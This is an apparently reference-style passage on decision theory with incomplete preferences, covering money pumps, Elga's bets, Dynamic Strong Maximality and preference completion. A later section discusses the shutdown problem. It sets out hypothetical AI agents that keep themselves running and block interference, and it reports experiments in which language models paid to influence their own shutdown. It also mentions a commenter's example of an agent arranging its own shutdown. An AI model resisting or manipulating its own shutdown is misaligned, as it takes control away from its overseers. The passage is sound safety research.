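A naive agent compares the plans still open to it, starts on an acceptable one, and compares again at the next choice. In the single-sweetening case, the agent accepts B because both acceptable plans begin that way, and then keeps B or takes A+. Neither outcome is strictly worse than any other it could have had.

This agent can miss the sure gain from Elga's bets. It may plan to accept only Bet B, and so refuse Bet A. When Bet B is offered, the only plans left are accepting Bet B alone and taking no bets, and the agent prefers neither to the other. Accepting both bets, the plan that beat taking none, is no longer possible, so the agent may change its mind, refuse Bet B and end with nothing. The original money pump works in the same way. The agent swaps A for B, planning to stop there, but then finds A- acceptable because A is no longer available.

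A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, so it considers only plans that it would carry out. When there is a gap at the last choice, backward induction can't predict what the agent will choose, so Rabinowicz proposed a splitting procedure in 1995. The agent solves the problem once for each choice it might make at the gap, then compares the solutions. In the single-sweetening case, if the agent would go on to take A+, accepting B is better than keeping A. If it would stop at B, it may accept or refuse. The solutions are A+, B and A, and the agent rules out A because A+ is better.

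With Elga's bets, the agent must consider what it would do about Bet B both after accepting Bet A and after refusing it.

| Bet B after accepting A | Bet B after refusing A | Accepting A leads to | Refusing A leads to | Better choice about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | both bets | Bet B only | neither (gap) |
| accept | refuse | both bets | no bets | accept |
| refuse | accept | Bet A only | Bet B only | neither (gap) |
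| refuse | refuse | Bet A only | no bets | neither (gap) |

In the bottom row, the agent can end with no bets, but the final comparison removes that solution because accepting both bets beats it. The agent then follows one of the remaining solutions unless it finds what Rabinowicz calls "a positive reason for deviation", and a gap is not such a reason.

An agent that treats its later choice as a matter of chance can still end up refusing both bets. Splitting avoids this by letting the agent decide now how it will settle a later gap. People whose bets depend on a passing whim, as in Mahtani's example of the rain ticket, may be unable to decide in advance.

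A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers something else. Edward McClennen introduced this kind of agent in 1990, and AI alignment researchers discuss an informal version of the idea as "updatelessness". In the single-sweetening case a resolute agent ends up with B or A+, and with Elga's bets it carries out one of the three acceptable plans.

A resolute agent must sometimes act against its preferences, though not in either of these two examples. The gamma-maximin agent described earlier pays $49 for a ticket on a fair coin and then hears news that makes its probabilities imprecise. If it is resolute, it planned to keep the ticket, so it must now refuse an offer of $20 for it, even though it would prefer to accept.

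### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule that protects a naive agent without requiring it to act against its preferences. The rule builds on one for single menus from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Richard Bradley 2015). Richard Bradley is not the Bradley who wrote about Dutch and Czech books.

Richard Bradley's example is a teacher who ranks three pupils by their ranges of marks.

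| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as level. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. These preferences are not transitive, but Bradley thinks they are reasonable given what the teacher can tell from the marks.

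If the teacher can give one prize, the permissive rule allows Ann or Carol, because nobody ranks above either. Bradley finds this odd. Bob can't have the prize while Ann is there, and Carol is exactly as good as Bob. His rule, Strong Maximality, excludes Carol too:

An option x is strongly maximal in a menu if the agent strictly prefers no option in the menu to x or to any option linked to x by a chain of indifferences within the menu.

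Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves something to choose from a finite set of options if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, which means that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. When preferences are transitive, Strong Maximality allows the same choices as the permissive rule. This holds for the agents discussed so far, because unanimity among valuations makes preferences transitive.

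Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies this test to plans and adds a condition about the past. A plan p is permissible at a node if and only if:

(a) p is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node; and

(b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy than p at an earlier node.

Here "more choiceworthy" has to mean that the other plan was strongly maximal at the earlier node and p was not. If it meant that the agent strictly preferred the other plan to p, the rule would fail in the simplest money pump. The agent there starts with three plans, which end with A, B and A-. The first two are strongly maximal, but the third is not, because the agent strictly prefers A to A-. Once the agent has swapped A for B, both B and A- meet condition (a). Condition (b) still excludes A-, even though the agent never strictly preferred B to A-, because B was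 strongly maximal at the start and A- was not.

Similarly, an agent that has refused Bet A must accept Bet B, because "no bets" was unacceptable at the start. An agent that has accepted Bet A may accept or refuse Bet B. In Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, the agent refuses the first two offers and ends with B or A, without paying anything. The Caprice Rule gives the same verdicts in all these cases.

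Condition (b) only narrows down the plans that already meet condition (a), so it never makes the agent act against a preference. It also leaves the agent more freedom than resolute choice does. An agent that accepted B intending to keep it may still go on to A+, since both plans were acceptable from the start.

### What the six propositions prove

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen notes that any opportunistic agent is also unexploitable. The six propositions concern different combinations of agent and rule.

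| | Agent and rule | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | myopic, Strong Maximality | certainty, Suzumura consistency | unexploitable |
| 2 | naive, DSM | certainty | a plan is permissible at the start exactly when its continuation is permissible later |
| 3 | naive, DSM | uncertainty, material planning, stable preferences, plan-independent probabilities | same as 2 |
| 4 | sophisticated with splitting, Strong Maximality | Suzumura consistency | no guarantee of opportunism |
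| 5 | sophisticated with splitting, DSM | certainty, Suzumura consistency | the agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | sophisticated, DSM | uncertainty, material planning, stable preferences | same as 2 |

Proposition 1 does not assume that the agent has foresight. A forcing pump must lead the agent round a cycle that contains a strict preference, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. The agent may still lose to a non-forcing pump, which is why the other results are necessary. Proposition 2 implies that a naive agent using DSM can reach all and only the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start. Petersen finds this unsurprising when the agent faces no uncertainty.

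The results for uncertainty need further assumptions. Under material planning, a plan specifies what to do for every outcome of chance, and each valuation scores the plan by the probability-weighted average of its continuations' scores. Stable preferences don't change as the agent moves through the tree. If probabilities are plan-independent, the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This last assumption fails if, for example, a predictor has filled a transparent box according to what it expects the agent to do after looking inside. Proposition 6 also covers such cases.

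Petersen traces the negative result, Proposition 4, to the local comparisons in backward induction. Suppose the teacher in Bradley's pupils example must either give the prize to Carol now or choose between Ann and Bob later. The teacher would choose Ann later, so the present choice is between Carol and Ann. There is a gap between them, so the teacher may pick Carol. Yet Strong Maximality excludes Carol from a menu of all three, because she is level with Bob and Ann ranks above him. Backward induction discards Bob before comparing Carol with Ann, so he cannot count against Carol. DSM avoids this mistake by checking each plan against all the plans available at the node.

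There is no separate proposition for resolute agents. They choose an acceptable plan at the start and always follow it, so they cannot end with an outcome that was unacceptable at that point.

### Agents with several probability functions

The framework behind these results represents an agent by a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a desirability function. But the proofs assume that all the pairs share one probability function, so they apply to someone who can't weigh money against music but not directly to someone who can't say how likely rain is.

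Elga's bets cause no difficulty, because the agent learns nothing between them. Each of the four plans has a fixed expected value at each probability. Those values can serve as scores, like the scores of A and B, so the reasoning for the case of certainty applies unchanged.

Trees in which the agent learns something between choices are harder to handle, but half of the equivalence in Proposition 3 extends to them easily. Suppose that after some piece of news, changing the rest of plan p is better according to every probability function in the set. Then, before the news, p with that change was already better than the original p according to every function that gave the news a positive chance. So if a plan is unbeaten at the start, no alternative beats its continuation later.

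Under the other half of the equivalence, the agent never finds the rest of a plan acceptable if the whole plan was unacceptable at the start. Petersen proves this half only for agents with a single probability function. So none of the six propositions shows that DSM protects an agent whose probabilities become less precise as it learns, which is the case where gamma-maximin failed.

### Can inconsistent choices be safe?

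Petersen's positive results still assume minimal consistency, but the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden had already shown in 2001 that an agent can be safe without it. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement of maximal opportunism, which roughly means taking every sure gain on offer. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while violating all the standard consistency assumptions.

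Suppose the university candidate with cyclic preferences chooses in a cycle when offered two contracts on their own. When facing a known series of trades, however, the candidate considers the whole series and never follows a plan if another leads to the same contract with more money. This candidate never pays to return to the original contract and never passes up free money. The cycle appears only when an observer compares choices from different series, whereas a money pump has to work within a single series.

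Deriving orthodox preferences from safety requires an assumption about how choices in different decision trees are related. Cubitt and Sugden stated two conditions which, combined with maximal opportunism, imply that a single ranking explains the agent's choices and that those choices obey the sure-thing principle. (Under this principle, if two gambles give the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them.) Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability is also an assumption about different trees. It requires an agent to treat the end of a long series like a separate, shorter one, and plan rules reject this requirement.

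### Sally's second bet

Elga argues that a rational agent offered Bet A and then Bet B would not refuse both. He considers two rules that would prevent an imprecise agent from doing so. Under Plan, an agent that refuses Bet A forms a plan to accept Bet B and then follows it. Under Sequence, the agent may refuse either bet but not both.

His objection concerns Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise probability for rain. In one situation, she refuses Bet A and is then offered Bet B. In another, she is offered only Bet B. Both rules permit her to refuse Bet B in the second situation but not in the first. Yet each choice about Bet B has the same monetary consequences in both situations, and her beliefs about the rain are the same too. Elga concludes that one refusal cannot be rational and the other irrational.

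One could reply that in the first situation Sally would be breaking her plan. Elga answers that if Sally minds breaking plans, she cares about something besides money, which changes the example. If she doesn't mind, the rule "Don't break plans!" has no more authority over her than the rule "Don't break mirrors!"

The objection is strong because Sally gave up the $5 gain when she refused Bet A, and accepting Bet B now would not bring it back. She can only have Bet B alone or nothing, and she has no preference between them, so the outcomes still open to her give her no reason to accept Bet B.

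Her reason for accepting it comes from the start of the series, when she can compare different habits for settling gaps. If a habit sometimes leads her to refuse both bets, she would do better, at every probability of rain, with one that leads her to accept both on those occasions. She therefore has a good reason to rule out refusing both, and the dispute is about whether that reason still counts once Bet A has gone. McClennen and David Gauthier, who defend resolute choice, hold that it can, since people who keep to their plans satisfy their desires better overall. Elga is more persuaded by an objection from Michael Bratman, who adapted J. J. C. Smart's charge that some utilitarians worship rules.

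Smart was criticizing people who follow a rule when they could do more good by breaking it. Sally would not do better by her own standards if she refused Bet B, so his criticism has less force against her. If Elga is right, Sally can ignore her history without being irrational, but it doesn't follow that she has any reason to ignore it. Bradley and Steele go further and claim that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

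### A forum dispute about identical choices

In July 2026 Vasco Grilo, who agrees with Elga, posted a summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Michael St Jules argued in a comment that an imprecise agent can avoid refusing both bets without any plan or commitment. The agent might end up with no bets if it refuses Bet A, but not if it accepts. In a case-by-case comparison of the possible results, accepting Bet A is sometimes better, and otherwise there is a gap. St Jules proposed ignoring the gaps, which leaves only reasons to accept.

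Grilo responded with arguments that he had asked the AI model Claude to write on Elga's behalf. In its central objection, Claude considered three ways the agent might treat Bet B: always accept it, always refuse it, or accept it only after accepting Bet A. Accepting Bet A is better only in the last case. In the other two, the agent has a gap at Bet A. The same is true if the agent accepts Bet B only after refusing Bet A, a case Claude left out. So the argument works only for an agent that treats two identical choices differently, which Elga said Sally has no reason to do. St Jules replied that Grilo had prompted Claude to defend a position instead of weighing the arguments fairly.

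Claude's objection overlooks that St Jules needs only the possibility that the agent would choose in this way, which an agent with a gap can't rule out. If the agent would decide on Bet B by tossing a coin, with a separate coin for each answer to Bet A, each row of the earlier table has a one in four chance. Accepting Bet A then does better than rejecting it in one row and worse in none.

But suppose instead that a single toss settles what the agent would do about Bet B, whether it accepts or refuses Bet A. Then only the top and bottom rows can occur, and accepting Bet A never does better than refusing it. The agent will face Bet B only once, after either accepting or refusing Bet A, so no one can tell from its behavior which of these descriptions is correct. It would be strange if whether the agent should accept Bet A depended on which one is correct.

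St Jules's argument, like Gustafsson's precaution rule, relies on ignoring the gaps. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse Bet B, whether or not it accepts Bet A. Then at a probability of 80 per cent, refusing Bet A is worth $5 more on average than accepting it. A defender of the argument has to explain why the agent should ignore that $5.

St Jules's second argument used Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will take a stranded traveller to town only after predicting that the traveller will pay on arrival. Travellers who can commit to paying get to town, even though they would rather keep the money once they are there. St Jules thought that if commitment is reasonable for the traveller, agents with imprecise preferences should be able to use it too. Claude replied that the traveller's commitment changes what the driver does, whereas Sally's affects nobody else.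 That difference is real, but the comparison also favours Sally, because she can keep her commitment without acting against a preference and the hitchhiker can't.

Another commenter, Evan, suggested treating the two bets as one choice among four options and ruling out "no bets" at the start. Evan accepted that this is close to Elga's Sequence rule. The proposal also leaves the original problem unsolved, because the agent will still have a preferential gap between Bet B and "no bets" when only those two options are left.

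### Parts and wholes in a single gamble

A similar conflict between the parts and the whole can arise when an agent makes just one choice. Suppose a fair coin determines which of two states obtains, and let B+ = (5, 11).

| | State 1 | State 2 | Value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A+ = (11, 5) | B+ = (5, 11) | (8, 8) |
| Second gamble | B = (4, 10) | A = (10, 4) | (7, 7) |

A+ and B are separated by a gap in state 1, as are B+ and A in state 2. But on both valuations, the first gamble scores 8 and the second scores 7.

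If the agent learned which state obtained, it would have no preference between the two gambles, whichever state it was. This suggests that it should have none now. But comparing them with a third gamble, which gives A in state 1 and B in state 2, suggests that the agent should prefer the first gamble to the second. The first is better than the third in both states, and the third offers the same chances of the same outcomes as the second, so it is hard to see why the agent should treat the second and third differently.

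In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) call choices of this kind "opaque sweetening" and defend the preference for the first gamble. They reject the appeal to what a fully informed agent would choose. They argue instead from transitivity, the sure-thing principle and the claim that agents may reason from the probabilities of outcomes, at least when no gaps are involved.

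Lederman's Negative Dominance axiom permits this preference. It requires only that the agent strictly prefer some outcome of the first gamble to some outcome of the second. The agent meets this requirement because it strictly prefers A+ to A. These outcomes occur in different states, which the axiom allows.

A stronger axiom, Vagueness Sure Thing, which Lederman attributes to Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, does forbid it. Under this axiom, if there is a gap between two options and a gap between another two, there must also be a gap between the corresponding mixtures. Lederman argues that this is too strong, because the first gamble gives the agent improved versions of the second gamble's outcomes with the same chances.

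Negative Dominance rules out some preferences that both valuations share, such as preferring an even chance of A or B to M = (6, 6). For an agent with complete preferences, the axiom is very weak. It requires only that if every outcome of one lottery is at least as good as every outcome of a second, the agent does not strictly prefer the second.

Lederman's proof that the axiom conflicts with independence shows how the judgement about the whole arises. The consumer who can't trade off apples against oranges provides an example, where (2, −1) means gaining two apples and losing an orange.

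1. The consumer is indifferent between the status quo and an even chance of gaining or losing two apples. The same goes for two oranges.
2. By independence, the consumer is also indifferent between the status quo and a lottery with equal chances of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2).
3. Improve (−2, 0) to (−2, 2), and (0, −2) to (2, −2). The consumer now strictly prefers the lottery to the status quo.
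4. The outcomes (0, 2) and (−2, 2) differ only in apples, and an even chance of them is as good as (−1, 2). Similarly, an even chance of (2, 0) and (2, −2) is as good as (2, −1).
5. By independence again, the consumer strictly prefers an even chance of (−1, 2) and (2, −1) to the status quo, although there is a gap between each of these outcomes and the status quo.

Each step looks harmless, but regrouping the outcomes in step 4 causes the problem. Keeping independence, as Petersen's way of scoring plans does, means accepting that a whole can be better even when none of its parts is better.

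This creates a problem for plan rules when chance comes before choice. Suppose the agent first learns the state, then chooses between A+ and B in state 1, or between B+ and A in state 2. The plan "B in state 1, A in state 2" is the second gamble, and the plan "A+ in state 1, B+ in state 2" beats it.

But choosing B in state 1 is also part of the plan "B in state 1, B+ in state 2", which is worth (4.5, 10.5) and which no plan beats. Choosing A in state 2 is part of the plan "A+ in state 1, A in state 2", which is worth (10.5, 4.5) and which no plan beats either. An agent that adopts a new plan after learning the state could therefore justify choosing B in state 1 and A in state 2. Petersen's equivalence holds in this case only if the agent distinguishes plans by what they would have prescribed in the state that did not occur.

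A ticket on a fair coin raises the same problem when news makes an agent's probabilities less precise. Suppose the ticket costs $45 and is offered only after the agent hears the news. The plan to buy it whatever the news says has an expected value of $5 at every probability in the set. After either piece of news, the agent has a preference gap between buying and refusing. Each refusal is part of some unbeaten plan, but the plan to refuse in both cases is beaten by the plan to buy in both.

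In a single round, the agent ends with something it does not rank below the alternative. But suppose it faces a thousand rounds, each offering A+ or B in state 1 and B+ or A in state 2. If it always takes B in state 1 and A in state 2, it will average about 7 per round on both valuations, when it could have averaged about 8. It can avoid this shortfall by keeping to one unbeaten plan throughout, or by treating the thousand rounds as a single decision tree.

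## Whether protected agents still have incomplete preferences

An agent can avoid the shortfall in those thousand rounds by always taking the sweetened option, A+ or B+. An agent with complete preferences that ranked A+ and B+ equally, and both above A and B, would make the same choices. This raises the worry that agents can protect themselves only by giving up the gaps in their preferences.

A completion of an agent's preferences is a ranking without gaps that agrees with all the agent's existing strict preferences. An agent might adopt one because it expects to do better by its own standards with the gaps filled. Or it might keep its gaps but follow a rule that makes it behave as if it had filled them. Either way, a defence of incomplete preferences would succeed only by making the gaps irrelevant to what the agent does.

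### Committing to trades in advance

John Wentworth had defended committees that trade only when no member objects, but an argument from Nate Soares changed his mind. He and David Lorell now argue that such a committee would do better to complete its preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
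|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. If they hold mushroom and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni, they keep the mushroom. This is the single-sweetening case again, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A+.

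John and David can avoid the loss by making a deal before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Together they then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both of them gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose they expect to be able to swap mushroom for anchovy on 20 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on 60 others. The deal gives John 60 × 2 − 20 × 1 = 100 extra units of utility but costs David 60 × 1 − 20 × 2 = 20. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide which vetoes go. If David gives up his veto with a probability of one third, the pair can expect 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 more pepperoni and as many anchovy as before, so each gains 20 on average. (If they draw lots once and David keeps his veto, John ends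 up 20 worse off.)

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee can gain like this whenever it prefers one option to another and has a gap between a third option and both of them. If it can commit itself freely, it will keep making such gains until no such pattern remains. Its options then fall into tiers, with no preference between options in the same tier. If it prefers X to Y, it must also prefer everything in X's tier to Y, or the pattern would reappear. Numbering the tiers from the bottom up gives a utility function.

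The argument works only if John and David agree about which offers are likely, commitments are easy to make, and the trades are possible. A commenter imagined the two of them on a desert island, waiting for a boat with room for one. Whoever stays behind will die, and death can't be reversed, so neither will give up his place in return for a later trade. Wentworth accepted that the argument might fail when a trade has no chance of happening, since filling the gap in preferences then gains nothing.

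### Does an agent with foresight need the commitment?

Thornley replies that John and David lose out because they follow a status-quo rule and ignore later offers, not because their preferences are incomplete. The Caprice Rule rejects any sequence of trades that is worse than another available sequence. An agent that follows it would accept anchovy if it knew that pepperoni came next, so it would have nothing to gain from a commitment. If it doesn't know about the pepperoni, it can still miss the gain, but then it has no reason to change its preferences.

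Wentworth and Lorell had anticipated part of this. They suggested that a designer, evolution or a training process might have the foresight, and that only the finished agent would be short-sighted. Thornley accepts that a designer could have reason to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. But this differs from the usual conclusion that advanced agents will complete their own preferences to avoid losses.

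Thornley adds that filling a gap need not help the designer. Suppose a short-sighted agent will face one of two series, each with a probability of 0.5. In one, choosing B over A leads to an offer of A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other, choosing A over B leads to an offer of B+, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the chance of a dominated result (one strictly worse than another it could have had) is

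0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The designer can set p to any value from 0 to 1 without changing this. If the first series has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, committing the agent to B lowers the chance to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use the Caprice Rule.

This calculation concerns only the agent's first choice. Suppose p is 0.5 and the agent accepts the second trade half the time. If the designer makes it always accept, it ends with A+ instead of B in one case in eight, and with B+ instead of A in another eighth of cases. On the earlier scores, the first change adds 7 on v₁ and subtracts 5 on v₂, and the second does the reverse, so the agent's average rises by 0.25 on both valuations. The chance of a dominated result is still 0.5, but the designer has a good reason to make the agent prefer A+ to B and B+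 to A, much as Wentworth and Lorell predict.

### Uncertain offers

Wentworth objects to the Caprice Rule mainly because real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. John and David may think carefully about the future and still not know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. Wentworth suspects that rules like this one rely on the small decision trees in the literature, which implicitly rule out most trades.

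Thornley extends the rule to such cases by treating a choice as a lottery over its possible outcomes. Suppose there is an even chance that an offer of A+ will follow B, and that the agent would accept it with probability p. Choosing B is then a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. If the agent prefers this lottery to A, it chooses B. If it has a gap between them, it may choose either, and neither choice is dominated.

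With the usual scores, an agent sure to accept A+ would value the lottery at (7.5, 7.5). A is worth (10, 4), which is higher on one score and lower on the other, so the agent can't compare the two and may keep A. A commenter objected that keeping A still looks like a mistake, because choosing B and taking A+ when possible leads either to something better than A or to something the agent can't compare with A.

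St Jules relied on the same principle in arguing that an agent should accept the first of Elga's bets. Thornley shows that it leads to a cycle. Take a coin toss, and compare these options in order:

1. B for certain
2. B- on heads and A+ on tails
3. A for certain
4. A- on heads and B+ on tails
5. B for certain

Each option is strictly better than the next if the coin lands one way, and there is a preferential gap between them if it lands the other way, so the principle would make the agent prefer B to itself. The principle therefore can't be a general requirement, and Thornley can reasonably say that keeping A isn't dominated.

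Wentworth's point about small trees is harder to answer. Suppose an agent with finitely many valuations treats its whole future as one tree and can randomize between plans. By a standard result about convex sets, any plan that no other plan beats on every valuation maximizes some weighted average of the valuations. With two valuations, this means that it maximizes

w·v₁ + (1 − w)·v₂

for some w between 0 and 1. (Without randomizing, this could fail for options like M, which only a lottery between A and B beats.) So if an agent plans its whole life well by its own standards, an observer can always describe what it does as maximizing a single utility function.

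### What the agent may do and what it does

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen calls the gradual loss of preference gaps through repeated choice "trammelling". Petersen and Eric Chen argue that a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality does not cause trammelling when the agent knows the decision tree or has probabilities for its possible structures. Their argument depends on distinguishing the choices an agent's preferences permit from those they require and those the agent actually makes.

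They illustrate this with a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. The mule picked arbitrarily between two acceptable plans and is now carrying one out, so its predictability doesn't mean it has come to prefer hay.

Petersen gives another example in reply to a comment. An agent first picks A or B+, then picks A+ or B, and keeps both picks. The table shows the total scores.

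| First pick | Second pick | Total by v₁ | Total by v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | 21 | 9 |
| A | B | 14 | 14 |
| B+ | A+ | 16 | 16 |
| B+ | B | 9 | 21 |

The agent must not pick A and then B, because B+ and A+ together are better on both valuations. It may choose any of the other three pairs, each of which is best on some weighting of the valuations. No complete ranking makes all three equally good. Such a ranking would have to rank A equal to B+ and A+ equal to B, which is impossible because A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B. The gaps in the agent's preferences therefore still affect which choices it may make, even though any single sequence of choices fits a complete ranking.

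Wentworth objects that only the resulting behaviour matters. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, so the rule merely "frontloads all the trammelling". He is concerned about AI systems that people want to be able to switch off. An agent with a preferential gap between being switched off and staying on might arbitrarily pick a plan that keeps it on, and then stop anyone from interfering with that plan.

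Petersen replied that what the agent may choose shows which outcomes it is willing to exchange. If A and B are both acceptable, it doesn't mind shifting probability between them, but if only A is acceptable, it will resist shifting probability from A to B. Petersen added that Thornley's proposal for shutdown includes further requirements that determine what the agent does. Wentworth then asked again whether such an agent will keep refusing to pay to switch between being on and off, while still paying to improve what happens in either case. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave under Dynamic Strong Maximality and Thornley's other requirements together, so the question stayed open.

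Which of them is right depends partly on how often the agent starts afresh. If a company runs many copies of a system and each copy picks its own plan, the gaps show up as variation between copies. A single agent that makes one plan for its whole life shows no such variation, and Wentworth's description fits it well.

Another commenter pointed out that a gap can stop affecting the agent's choice at one step even if it survives in the final outcome. In the single-sweetening case, the agent must trade A for B despite the gap between them. If B meant being switched off for a while, the agent would reliably arrange to be switched off to make A+ available.

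Thornley's answer to the worry about shutdown relies on more than preferential gaps. Resisting shutdown normally uses up resources, which leaves the agent worse off no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley would train agents to strictly prefer not to resist in such cases, and filling a gap cannot reverse a strict preference. The answer is weaker if resisting uses nothing the agent needs, which could happen when a system has idle computing capacity.

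### Options that nobody foresaw

An agent can't plan for an offer it has never thought of. Petersen proves that if a tree turns out to be longer than the agent believed but contains no new options, the agent's choice between the options acceptable at the start remains arbitrary. If new options appear, its choice may no longer be arbitrary. Suppose an agent chooses B over A+, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers to exchange B for A. Petersen's extended rule forbids the agent to take anything worse than an option it knowingly passed up, so it must keep B, even though it has a gap between A and B.

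Suppose the options divide into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Petersen also proves that the agent's choice is then sure to stay arbitrary between at least as many options as there are classes. These always include the best option in each class, because an agent that chooses it can't have passed up anything better.

An agent with the valuations v₁ and v₂ meets this condition only if the options on offer are similar enough. Sweetening A by 7 gives (17, 11), which is better than both A and B. The agent must choose this option over both if it is available, but still can't compare A with B, so the options no longer divide into classes. The bound is more useful for gaps that no sweetening can close. Petersen's proofs for unforeseen options also leave out chance events.

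### Would the agent defend its gaps?

Even if a choice rule leaves an agent's gaps intact, the agent may not mind losing them. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to stop anyone from reversing that preference, because it would then choose y when it could have x. But if the agent has a gap between x and y, and someone makes it prefer x, it will then choose x. Its present preferences already permit that choice, so it has no reason to resist the change.

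Filling one gap can also fill others. If the agent comes to prefer A to B+, transitivity requires it to also prefer A to B, A+ to B+ and A+ to B.

Wentworth suggested that an agent following the Caprice Rule may be indifferent to completing its preferences in advance because it expects to complete them anyway, one choice at a time. Thornley thinks the agent is indifferent for the simpler reason that filling a gap in its preferences would never lead it to make a choice it now disprefers. An agent would have to choose from a very wide range of options before its preferences became complete, and that might never happen.

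Thornley has considered two possible remedies. The first is an argument by the philosopher Tim L. Williamson that agents will often want to keep their gaps, since filling one can lead an agent to choose between other options in ways that now look bad to it. Thornley was not convinced by a short version of this argument. The second is to train the agent to value keeping its pattern of preferences as a goal in itself, but Thornley would not want to depend on that.

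### Why build agents with gaps?

AI safety researchers care about this question mainly because of the shutdown problem. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training AI agents to have no preference between courses of events that differ in length, so that they have no reason to give anything up to delay or hasten their shutdown. Indifference would not be enough, because an indifferent agent would prefer the longer course if it were slightly improved.

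Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*) trained agents along these lines by penalizing them for repeatedly choosing courses of the same length. They then tested language models in a new setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The training roughly halved the average probability that a model would do so. For Qwen it fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and for Llama the figure was 0.42 before training and 0.23 afterwards.

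In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that what makes such agents safe also makes them perform worse. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. A fully trained agent plays the short game half the time, however many coins the long game would add. The agent loses nothing by its own preferences, since it doesn't rank long games above short ones, but whoever wants the coins gets fewer of them.

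Other reasons have nothing to do with shutdown. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents designed as optimizers cannot recognize choices between incommensurable options. Some combine their objectives into a single score, which assumes completeness. Others list every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Such a list can't distinguish a gap from indifference, or even from a clear preference. If the objectives were saving lives and enjoying cake, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the list.

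An agent with a set of valuations could distinguish options that are hard to compare from equally good ones by checking whether slightly improving one option settles the choice. It could then tell a person that the options are hard to compare, instead of silently picking one. Wang thinks a further problem would remain, because people often resolve hard choices by deliberating until they form a preference, but an AI agent could do so only if its designers let it modify its own objectives.

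*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) is about gaps in human preferences. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will look irrational to an AI assistant that assumes complete preferences. The assistant may then have less reason to defer to them.

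This is a good argument for building assistants that can represent the gaps in someone else's preferences, but an assistant could do that without having any gaps itself. Benavoli and colleagues don't rely on gaps to solve the shutdown problem either. They give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, so no amount of success at other tasks can make up for disobeying it.

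## A counterparty that designs the offers

Most of the protections described so far concern trades fixed in advance. A counterparty that wants to profit from the agent can instead watch what the agent accepts, work out how the agent chooses, and pick each new offer in response. Some rules that protect an agent in a known decision tree fail against such a counterparty.

### The game and three guarantees

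Suppose the counterparty knows the agent's valuations and choice rule, and can see what the agent holds. In each round, it offers one option in exchange for the current holding. The agent either accepts or keeps what it holds, and the counterparty then makes another offer or leaves. The agent knows nothing about later offers except what the counterparty tells it.

An agent in this game might want any of three guarantees:

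1. No sure loss: it never ends with something that every valuation ranks below an option it has held or turned down.
2. No loss by any valuation: no valuation ranks its final holding below anything it held earlier.
3. No missed sure gain: it never ends with something strictly worse than other answers to the same counterparty would have secured.

The rules already described can secure the first two, but no rule can secure the third, because it depends on what the counterparty would have offered if the agent had answered differently. (This argument and the ones below about repetition, steering and promises are this reference's own.) Suppose the agent holds A = (10, 4) and faces one of two counterparties, both of which begin by offering B = (4, 10).

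| | If the agent accepts B | If the agent refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| First counterparty | offers A+ = (11, 5) for B | leaves |
| Second counterparty | leaves | offers B+ = (5, 11) for A |

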